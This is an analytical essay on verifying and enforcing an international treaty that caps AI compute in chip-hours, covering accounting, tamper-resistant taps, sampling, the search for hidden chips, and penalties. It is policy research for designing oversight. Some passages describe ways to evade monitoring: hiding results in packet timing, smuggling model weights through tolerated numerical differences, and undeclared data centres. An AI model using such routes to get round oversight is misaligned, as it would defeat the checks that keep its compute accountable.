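The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has worked much like this. The original text required developed countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. If later talks had failed, those cuts would still have applied.

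Members of the Montreal Protocol can change its limits in two ways. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. Tightening the limits on a chemical already covered requires only an adjustment. Under Article 2, a member circulates its proposal at least six months before a meeting. If the members cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every member without ratification, normally six months after the official notice.

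The members used this process repeatedly. In 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the main transitional substitutes, by ten years. They have reached consensus each time, though the possibility of a vote presumably helped.

A compute treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments. Parties could change the size of the cap by adjustment, while a new kind of limit, such as one on the size of training runs, would need an amendment. Under the Montreal timetable, the proposal and notice periods together take at least a year. If capacity doubled every nine months, it would grow 2.5-fold in that year. Two or three months for each step would suit AI better.

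The ozone treaty also had the advantage that chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, which made each cut cheaper than negotiators had feared. Computation has no comparable substitute. More efficient algorithms come closest, but they are one of the reasons for tightening the cap.

### How New START lapsed

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had the opposite default. It came into force in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) reports that each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, and inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The two governments used the extension in 2021, so the limits would end in February 2026 unless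 they made a new agreement.

Inspections under the treaty stopped well before its limits ended. The pandemic halted them in 2020, and the war in Ukraine prevented them from resuming. A former American official quoted by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension".

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year. According to a fact sheet by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told The New York Times that "if it expires, it expires" and that he would make a better agreement. The treaty ended on 5 February without a formal American answer. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped these weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath*.

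Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. An American official pointed out that the United States could deploy weapons it held in reserve, and complained that the treaty had never covered Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks. Two days before the treaty ended, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator for New START, had warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

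By mid-November 2026 there was still no replacement. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This is much less specific than an agreement on the number of warheads.

The lapse let the American government reopen questions that the treaty had settled, including who it should cover. A state that disliked its share of a compute cap could use an expiry date in the same way. Russia's conditional promise suggests that limits can outlive a treaty for a time, but each side then has to judge for itself whether the other is complying. Idle chips would be harder to watch than missiles in reserve, since an operator can switch them on in minutes.

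### Conduct before a review

Operators will prepare for a review as soon as they know its date. How they prepare depends on how the parties will set the new shares.

If shares follow past use, operators will avoid leaving hours unused. Suppose D needs only 150 of its 200 million hours, and next year's allocations will match this quarter's use. D could sell the other 50 million hours to B for at most $50 million, since B will pay up to a dollar an hour. But D would then lose 50 million hours in each of the next four quarters, worth $80 million to it at $0.40 an hour. D would do better to run useless work for those hours, which would cost only $4 million in electricity at one kilowatt per chip and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The remedy is to count transferred hours as used by the operator that gave them away.

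If the parties base cuts on who can most easily bear them, operators will hide their spare capacity. Idle chips suggest that an operator can manage with less, so it may leave new chips in a warehouse or spread light work across all its chips. If the cap is about to lapse, operators have a reason to show their spare chips instead, because these strengthen a threat to leave. The American remark about weapons in reserve, made the day after New START expired, fits this pattern.

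If shares follow installed capacity, operators will build before the review. D could gain 164 million hours a quarter by doubling its chips, worth about $390 million a year at $0.60 an hour. The chips would cost $3.9 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, roughly $31,000 for an H100, so buying them only to gain a larger share would take ten years to pay off. It would make more sense for D to bring forward a purchase it already planned, or to buy whatever old chips are cheapest for their official rating, even if it never meant to run them.

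The parties can prevent much of this by using data from before they announced the review, averaging several years, and limiting how much any share can change at once. They can do less about work that operators complete before a cut takes effect. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate and save training data beforehand. An operator that expects a cut could do the same without exceeding its current allocation.

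### A cut of 10%

Suppose the parties decide to lower the cap from 2,000 to 1,800 million hours. The simplest method takes 10% from everyone. The alternative is to spare work that has already begun. If $w_i$ is the number of hours that operator $i$ needs to finish such work, $a_i$ its old allocation and $R$ the total reduction, its new allocation $b_i$ is

$$b_i = a_i - R \times \frac{a_i - w_i}{\sum_j (a_j - w_j)}.$$

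| Operator | Old allocation | Needed for work already begun | After an equal cut | After a cut that spares work begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 720 | 680 |
| B | 600 | 450 | 540 | 570 |
| C | 400 | 250 | 360 | 370 |
| D | 200 | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

*All figures are in millions of hours. The amounts of work already begun are assumptions.*

Sparing work in progress from a cut helps B, which is in the middle of a large project, and hurts A. It also rewards operators for starting long jobs just before a cut. If A hurried to begin another 200 million hours of work, its new allocation would rise from 680 to 700 million hours, and the other three operators would lose 20 million hours between them.

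Equal cuts with a quarter's notice seem better. Many jobs would finish in that time, and most large training runs can pause and resume later. An operator with jobs that can neither finish in time nor pause could borrow compute hours and return them the following quarter, so starting jobs early would bring no lasting gain.

### Bringing in new limits safely

Operators may receive their new limits at different times because no central body changes them all at once. If every limit falls, the order does not matter. The combined limit drops from 2,000 million to 1,800 million hours as the operators respond, and the new cap holds once the last operator has confirmed.

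A review that also changes the shares needs more care, because some limits may rise while the cap falls. Suppose the new limits are 640 million hours for A, 500 for B, 440 for C and 220 for D.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old limits | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Safe order: A and B lower theirs | 640 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 1,740 |
| Safe order: C and D then raise theirs | 640 | 500 | 440 | 220 | 1,800 |
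| Wrong order: C and D raise theirs | 800 | 600 | 440 | 220 | 2,060 |
| Wrong order: A and B then lower theirs | 640 | 500 | 440 | 220 | 1,800 |

If some operators raise their limits before others lower theirs, the limits briefly add up to more than even the old cap allowed. As in a transfer between two operators, reductions must therefore come before increases. Each operator first moves to the lower of its old and new limits and sends the others a signed confirmation. Nobody raises a limit until every operator whose limit falls has confirmed. Until then, no operator's limit is above its old one, so the total cannot exceed the old cap. Afterwards, no limit is above its new one, so the total cannot exceed the new cap.

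If A does not reply, C and D have to wait, and the limits stay at 1,900 million hours. This does not last, because licences expire. If the change takes effect at the start of a quarter, A's chips can run on old weekly licences for at most one more week, or 84 million hours. That is far below A's new limit of 640 million, so the delay does no harm as long as the signers have the new list and deduct those hours.

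An emergency cut in the middle of a quarter is harsher because operators cannot give back hours they have already used. If they have worked at an even pace, they have 667 million hours left on day 60 and would have to cut those by 30% to keep the quarter's total to 1,800 million. By day 81 they have used all 1,800 million and would have to stop everything, including essential services, so a cut decided that late should come out of the next quarter.

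## Checking declared use and finding undeclared compute

Once the parties have settled the cap and the shares, each will want evidence that the others are keeping to them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, and rivals would hardly accept it on its own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the checking down into questions that amount to these:

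- Are the declared uses of computation true, and do they follow the rules?
- Have operators declared everything that their known data centres did?
- Are there data centres, or large collections of chips, that nobody has declared?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part.

If an operator misdescribes its declared work, its total doesn't change. But if B ran 10 million hours on chips it had reported as idle, or in a building missing from the list, the true world total would be 10 million hours higher than the reported one. A cap therefore depends far more on finding undeclared work and undeclared data centres than on confirming what the declared work was for. Baker and colleagues conclude that a limit on chips owned would require only a search for undeclared data centres. A limit on use also requires an account of what the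 known chips did. The purpose of the work matters only where the rules treat some hours differently, such as the hours C protects for hospitals.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting means adding up everything the known chips could have done, then finding a declared use or a proven idle period for nearly all of it. For operator B, inspectors would do it like this:

1. Count the chips. B lists 375,000 H100s. Inspectors pick serial numbers from the list and look for those chips, which would reveal any that B has moved elsewhere. They also pick racks in the building and look for their chips on the list, which would reveal any that B left off.
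2. Multiply by time. Over 2,160 hours, the chips could have worked for 810 million hours.
3. Subtract the declared work, which in this example is 590 million hours.
4. Subtract the idle time B can prove. Suppose 70,000 chips spent the quarter disconnected in sealed racks (151.2 million hours) and power meters show another 54 million idle hours.
5. Ask B to explain the remaining 14.8 million hours, or 1.8% of what the chips could have done.

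A power meter on the unit that feeds each server can show when that server's chips were working. Baker and colleagues think counting chip-hours needs no major research. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

A cap in FLOP would be much harder to check than one in chip-hours, because a chip may achieve from under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the declared jobs should have taken on well-run chips, and asking questions if they took much longer. Inspectors could also compare each server's pattern of power use with what they would expect from its declared job. Under a cap in chip-hours, B gains nothing by hiding a second job behind a declared one, because the hour counts in full either way.

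The 14.8 million hours may have innocent causes, such as broken chips, spares left switched on, or gaps in the logs. But if the treaty counts every hour B cannot prove idle as used, B's total is 604.8 million hours, which is 4.8 million over its allocation. This rule is harsh on an honest operator with poor logs, though B can improve its logs much more easily than its rivals can reconstruct them.

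### Designs that need no shared trusted chip

A meter is itself a piece of electronics, and whoever built it may have hidden something inside. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, recalls that nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and managed only extremely simple devices. The paper's design therefore uses no digital chip that both sides have to trust. It works as follows:

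1. Glass splitters copy the light in the fibres that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. A simple device called a network tap reads the copy.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of what each batch contained.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data. It cannot substitute a more innocent version, because the fingerprint would differ.
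4. The data goes to a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre. The room holds three small clusters built from different parts. The operator's side trusts one, the inspectors' side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster repeats the computation.
5. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. By default it is little more than a list of the hashes that passed.

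The operator also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. Both sides can examine the splitters under a microscope, since the simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together.

An AI computation is hard to repeat exactly. Chips round off numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya would have operators record the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together, so that the clusters can reproduce the order. Software written for this purpose has done so for a small model with 4 billion parameters.

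Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design the tap in more detail. An operator could try to smuggle results past a tap by encoding them in details of the traffic, such as the gaps between packets. Their gateway writes random numbers over the fields that could carry such a message and sends packets on a fixed schedule. To prevent either side from rigging the random numbers, each commits to a secret number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

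Under a cap, taps would be most useful for checking the hours that B reports as idle, because idle chips should not be receiving requests or sending answers. However, a tap at the edge of the cluster cannot detect work whose results stay in the building. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway does not directly prevent undeclared work and only makes it hard to get the results out. Hidden computation counts toward the cap even if its results never leave, so inspectors would still need the power meters.

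### What exists and what it would cost

Nobody has built the complete system, but many of its parts are already in use. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and record trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version wired into simpler hardware, but no such version exists yet.

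Cankaya and colleagues have run their gateway only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits (5 megabytes) per second. They estimate that 100,000 AI chips serving customers at full capacity would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Commercial hardware can handle that speed, and the researchers expect a small demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

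The same cluster would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. Storing all of it would take about 45,000 hard drives and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets rather than results.

The gateway's largest known leak is in the AI's answers. If inspectors tolerate small differences when they repeat a computation, an operator with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in those differences, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition therefore matters a great deal for a rule about which models an operator may train, but much less for a cap on hours.

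An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. This would not require a sealed room, but the proofs are very slow to produce. One system needs 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving only a sample of requests is more practical. Cankaya calculates that if 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 produced such proofs, they could establish with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rules.

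*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort that included building and installing special-purpose hardware. This seems plausible for a compute cap, which takes less information to verify than most such rules.

### How much random checks can prove

Inspectors cannot repeat every computation, but a small random sample can reveal a surprising amount. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and inspectors check $n$ records at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

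$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose 1% of B's records are false. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a sound record, so the chance that all 300 checks do is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The inspectors therefore have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one false record. This chance is almost the same whether B has a hundred thousand records or ten billion.

This calculation assumes that B commits to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will check, and that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of exposing at least one, and the inspectors need about 600 to reach 95%. The formula also does not cover jobs that B never recorded, because the inspectors cannot select them for checking.

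Another difficulty is that false records hiding 1% of the hours may make up far less than 1% of the records. Suppose B has a million records and a single false one conceals 6 million hours, or 1% of its allocation. The chance that 300 random checks include that record is 0.03%. Giving large jobs a higher chance of selection would not help if B had reported this job as small.

A better method is for the inspectors to draw from the inventory, picking a chip and an hour at random and asking B to show what that chip was doing. B cannot shrink the list they draw from, because it includes all 810 million chip-hours. If B used 8.1 million chip-hours while reporting the chips as idle, inspectors who asked 300 such questions would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

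Smaller violations require more checks. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 0.09% of the capacity of B's chips, so inspectors would need about 3,500 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. That is far more realistic than finding the run from totals alone, which would require measuring the world's total use to within 0.01%. But technical faults can cause false alarms. If a fault makes one sound record in a thousand fail its check, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

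### Chips that nobody has declared

None of these checks would find the unlisted fifth operator with 50,000 chips, whose 108 million hours a quarter are missing from everyone's accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and sorts them partly by how much access they require. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, while others need its permission.

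Supply records are the best place to start. According to the United Nations, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspections to confirm who has them and where. Tracking is much easier for new chips than for those already sold.

Smuggling can make sales records very inaccurate about where chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, so there is no public record of more than half the estimated total. Smuggling might differ under a treaty, because these buyers were evading American rules that China had never accepted. If the Chinese government wanted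 a treaty, it could find many of the chips itself and declare them. But smuggled chips would be especially useful to a government that wanted to cheat, because sales records place them elsewhere.

Electricity use and satellite images can reveal large sites. At about 1,000 watts per chip, the fifth operator would need 50 megawatts for computing, or 60–75 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. Infrared images might show the heat. If it spread the chips over 50 buildings, each would need only 1.2–1.5 megawatts and would be much harder to tell from an ordinary business. Scattering the chips would handicap a training project. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, says that the largest training run on scattered chips has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. But scattered chips use up the cap as fast as any others, because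 every chip-hour counts toward it wherever the chip is.

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and inspections useful only as supplements, since a state could put a data centre underground or underwater. Inspectors could follow IAEA practice and visit known sites during construction to check that the plans do not conceal extra rooms. A hidden site would also need builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

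Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a well-hidden site. Published contributor lists for large AI models range from 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, to 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 200 people knew about a hidden data centre and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%. A careful state would choose loyal staff and watch them, and AI may reduce the number it needs.

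To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant staff to an office the inspectors control. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer cannot tell who reported something. Financial rewards could help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

### Plan A's estimate of 98.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that the two countries would find the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites where each could inspect the other's.

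The essay first applies the 98.5% to all existing chips and later to China's alone. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 of the world's roughly 20 million chips, but only about 27,000 H100-equivalents of China's compute, counting the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. The 98.5% is a forecast of how well a search would go, and nobody has tried a search on this scale.

If 300,000 missing chips were as fast as H100s, they could supply 648 million H100-hours a quarter, enough for about 930 training runs at the draft treaty's limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that a state might secretly keep 1.5% of its compute, but calculates that AI on those chips would take more than a decade to start improving itself explosively. The deal should therefore achieve its aims before then. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million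 worldwide at the start of 2029.

That argument is weaker under a fixed compute cap. Declared compute grows quickly in Plan A, so a hidden stock of constant size becomes a smaller share of the total each year. A cap holds declared use down, while hidden chips can run all the time. In the four-operator example, a missing 1.5% would be about 19,000 chips, which could add 41 million hours a quarter, or 2% of the cap. If the parties lowered the cap to 25% of what the declared chips could do, the same hidden chips would add 6%. A tighter cap therefore requires a more thorough search for undeclared chips.

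### Who does the checking

Rival states can check each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They have a strong motive to look for violations, and their intelligence agencies can search for hidden sites without permission. National agencies have often discovered nuclear violations before the IAEA did. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States to detect Chinese violations and on China to detect American ones. This works only while the two remain rivals. If both wanted to exceed the cap, each might ignore the other's excess, and the smaller states would need their own inspectors.

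Operators could also check one another, since they know what a normal data centre looks like. Two operators that checked each other could agree to overlook violations, so a ring would be safer. If operators A and B were in one state and C and D in another, A could check C, C could check B, B could check D and D could check A. Each operator would then be checked by one from the other state, and none would check its own checker. State inspectors would still have to handle the detailed records, which competitors should not see.

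Evaluators could also work permanently inside each organisation, as Amodei proposed for frontier AI companies. For a cap, they would have to work at the data centres and not just at the developers that rent them. They could notice a newly occupied room or a rack running when it should be off, which an occasional visitor might miss. But people who work with a company's staff for years may come to trust them too much. Rotating the evaluators between sites and mixing nationalities in each team would reduce that risk.

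### Adding up figures that nobody may see

The allocations add up to no more than the cap, so local checks can show that the listed sites together stayed within it, even if nobody sees all the figures. Each operator's inspectors need only sign a statement that the operator used no more than its allocation, without saying how much it used.

This works only if all the statements are true. If each of four statements had an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that all were true would be about 81%. With 100 statements, it would be less than 1%. Even so, false statements may have little effect on total compute use. If five of 100 operators with equal allocations each exceeded them by 1%, the combined excess would be only 0.05% of the cap.

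The parties may also want to know the total. It would show how many hours went unused, which would help them set the next cap, and they could compare it with independent estimates from chip sales or electricity use. Secret sharing is a standard cryptographic method for adding up numbers while keeping each one secret.

Suppose four operators used 790, 590, 380 and 150 million hours. Each operator splits its figure, in millions, into four numbers. Three are random, and the fourth is chosen so that all four add up to the figure when only the last four digits of the sum are kept. Each operator keeps one number and sends one to each of the others.

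| Operator's secret figure | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 790 | 4,210 | 7,335 | 1,902 | 7,343 |
| B: 590 | 8,114 | 2,560 | 6,071 | 3,845 |
| C: 380 | 951 | 5,408 | 9,226 | 4,795 |
| D: 150 | 6,637 | 3,019 | 2,484 | 8,010 |
| Published sum | 9,912 | 8,322 | 9,683 | 3,993 |

Each operator publishes the sum of the shares it holds. The published sums add up to 31,910, and the last four digits give the true total of 1,910 million hours. Each share is a random number, so nobody can work out the underlying figure from one share alone.

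Some encryption methods can produce the same result by letting anyone combine encrypted reports into an encrypted total without being able to read them. If each state holds part of the decryption key, the states can decrypt the total together, but no state can decrypt a report alone. All the keyholders together could decrypt every report, so at least one has to be honest.

No method can hide what can be calculated from the total. If A, B and C share their figures, they can subtract their combined use from 1,910 to find D's. With only two operators, each would learn the other's figure. State X, which can see A's and B's records, would always learn the combined use of C and D.

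A private sum is also accurate only if the reports in it are. If D entered minus 100 million hours instead of its true 150 million, the total would be 250 million too low. Each report should therefore include an inspector's signature on the hidden figure and a zero-knowledge proof that the figure lies between zero and the operator's allocation. This proof takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, unlike a proof that an AI model ran correctly. These checks don't cover undeclared sites, which would send no report.

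Baker and colleagues describe another way to combine secret information, called Confidential Computing. Several parties send encrypted data to a protected chip, which runs only a program they have all approved. This method can handle much more complicated calculations than a sum, but everyone has to trust the chip. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technologies.

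### Objections about secrecy and surveillance

Operators fear that inspectors will steal their models or learn their customers' secrets. Even a hash can leak information if it covers only a few words, because an inspector can hash all the likely phrases and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could recover a typical phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They propose covering much more text with each hash, which makes guessing infeasible.

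Storing the data is a more serious problem. Operators would have to keep what passed through the taps, including their customers' conversations with AI systems, for as long as inspectors might ask for it. This could conflict with privacy law, and some AI companies now promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Plan A itself calls for consumer AI services to keep no data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing data for only a few days, keeping only a random sample, or letting large customers store their own. A cap on chip-hours could avoid most of the problem by relying on chip counts and power meters, which don't record what users asked.

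States may also object to revealing where their data centres are, since an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites, so declaring their locations would reveal relatively little.

Critics of Plan A have called its rules for registering and inspecting chips an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments already regulate the makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, without oppressing everyone else. The essay's guess is that the chip industry would go from about as regulated as the average American industry to more regulated than 95% of them. It also notes that American rules from January 2026 already require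 chip sellers to check the identity of certain customers.

This is a good reply to the complaint about registration, but a less convincing one about the search for the last 1.5%. Registration would mainly affect a few chip makers and data-centre companies, whereas finding small, well-hidden sites might require a state to watch electricity users, question engineers and reward people who inform on their employers. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could abuse them. The parties could also leave some chips unfound and make the declared allocations smaller to compensate. In the four-operator example, reserving 41 million hours for hidden chips would reduce each declared operator's allocation by about 2%.

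## Responding to a breach without a central enforcer

Suppose inspectors estimate that operator B used 612 million hours in the quarter, 12 million over its allocation. Four events could have produced that excess, and each requires a different response.

| Event | What happened at B | Evidence that supports it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering error | The meter or the conversion table was wrong | The same error appears where it hurts B as well as where it helps | Repay hour for hour and fix the meter |
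| Unavoidable overshoot | Running work could not stop in time | Logs show that B started nothing new after its hours ran out | Repay hour for hour |
| Negligence | Staff ignored a warning or a known fault | Messages and repair records show that they knew | Repay at a higher rate |
| Deliberate cheating | B ran work that it meant to hide | False records, bypassed meters or unlisted chips | Repay at the highest rate, with further penalties |

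If 200,000 of B's chips needed 48 hours to stop, overshoot explains at most 9.6 million chip-hours, leaving about 2.4 million unexplained. Metering error is harder to rule out by size, since a true figure 5% above the reading would mean 30 million unrecorded chip-hours. An operator cheating carefully would keep its excess within that margin, so inspectors have to examine B's records as well as its total.

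Negligence and cheating are the hardest causes of a breach to tell apart, because an operator that wants a low reading can leave a faulty meter unrepaired. It seems wise to make the operator offset every excess hour of compute whatever the cause, and to consider intent only when setting any extra penalty. The parties can then respond before they agree on the motive.

### From notice to response

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis of AI agreements at the point where inspectors detect a violation, and leave the response open. A procedure short enough to finish within a quarter could run as follows:

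1. Notice (one week). The party that found the discrepancy sends its figures to B and all the other parties.
2. Explanation (two weeks). B answers with job logs, meter readings and repair records.
3. Inspection (three weeks). Inspectors test B's explanation on site. If B obstructs them, the parties can demand a pause of the chips in question.
4. Finding (two weeks). A panel from states other than B's home state and its accuser decides which of the four events occurred and how many hours it involved.
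5. Response. The licence signers deduct the hours from B's next licences, and the parties apply any further penalty.

The panel also has to decide whether to blame B, a customer that rented B's chips, or state X, which hosts B. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties for this. A host government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do. If X reports B promptly, X is probably innocent, but if X had the records and kept quiet, it may be complicit.

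Parties can disagree about how much inspection is enough. According to an article in War on the Rocks, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

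A compute treaty needs a default in case the panel deadlocks. B could repay the 12 million hours at once and set aside the disputed penalty hours until the panel reaches a finding. B could not use those hours in the meantime, so it would gain nothing by prolonging the dispute.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let $p$ be the chance that the others detect an excess hour, and $k$ the hours of later allowance that B loses if they do. If B values an hour equally whenever it runs, it gains one hour by cheating and expects to lose $pk$. Cheating fails to pay when

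$$pk > 1.$$

With $p$ at 0.4, $k$ must exceed 2.5. B's 12 million hours would then cost it more than 30 million.

Delay weakens the penalty. If an hour when the penalty takes effect is worth only a fraction $d$ of an hour today, the condition becomes $pkd > 1$. If $d$ is 0.8 and the chance of detection is still 40%, $k$ must exceed about 3.1. An operator that expects the parties to loosen the cap will value later hours even less, because they will be less scarce.

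A high multiplier cannot make up for very poor detection. If D hid 100 million hours and owed 250 million, the debt would exceed its quarterly allocation of 200 million. Large multipliers also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose the panel wrongly blames an honest B for 12 million hours in one quarter out of twenty. At a multiplier of 2.5, B loses an average of 1.5 million hours a quarter, or 0.25% of its allocation. At a multiplier of 20, it loses 2%.

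### When a short burst brings a lasting advantage

The condition above assumes that one hour of computation can always make up for another. This is reasonable when the computation is used to answer customers' questions, but not if B can use a few hidden hours to build a system that keeps B ahead for years.

Suppose B hides $h$ hours and gains a lasting advantage that it values as much as $A$ further hours. Without delay, cheating fails to pay only if

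$$pkh > h + A, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{1 + A/h}{p}.$$

If B hides 10 million hours and values the advantage at 200 million, $k$ must exceed 52.5, so the penalty would take 525 million of B's 600 million hours. If it values the advantage at 2,000 million, the penalty would take more than eight quarters' allocation. B might well leave the treaty rather than accept the penalty.

The other parties would then have to act before the advantage becomes decisive, since they could not take it back afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause research on AI capabilities while each watches for a secret advance by the other. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and an undetected breakout 3.2. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in the race. The country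 that breaks out therefore expects

$$1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p),$$

which is less than 2.5 once $p$ exceeds about 32%.

Monitoring can be strong enough to make cheating a bad bet and still leave the world badly exposed if a government cheats anyway. On Gan's illustrative figures, such a government would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, about 4.5 times the most that either country would pay for.

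The time available for a response also shrinks if chips accumulate during the pause. In the model, a follower six months behind a halted leader needs 12 months to overtake it at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. At the assumed cost of detection, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends this to 31.8 months. A compute cap that allows idle chips has the same weakness, and limiting the number of chips owned would reduce it.

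Limits built into the chips could also slow the response. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a state might secretly learn to bypass the limits on its chips, while its rival would need time to disable its own. An agreement that only verifies how chips are used lets both sides restart quickly. A treaty with licences could shorten the rival's delay by letting each state release its own operators from the limits after a confirmed breakout, though this would also make the treaty easier to leave.

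### Why parties must sometimes punish the innocent

Meters are noisy, so parties that wait for certainty before responding will let many cheats go unpunished. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem. In its model, firms agree to restrict output, but each firm sees only its own output and the market price. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand fell.

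The firms keep to the agreement while the price stays above a trigger. If the price falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement. With a suitable trigger and a long enough punishment, no firm wants to cheat. The firms then know that every punishment follows a fall in demand and that nobody has cheated. They must still carry it out, because cheating would be profitable if they accepted weak demand as an excuse.

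The signal for a compute cap could be the total hours unaccounted for. In the example, that total has a standard deviation of 55 million hours when everyone is honest. Suppose an alarm suspends the cap for a year.

| Hours that trigger an alarm (millions) | False alarms per quarter under the cap | Extra chance of an alarm if someone hides 55 million | Share of time the cap is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
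| 180 | 0.05% | 1 percentage point | 99.8% |
| 90 | 5% | 21 points | 83% |
| 55 | 16% | 34 points | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 34 points | 33% |

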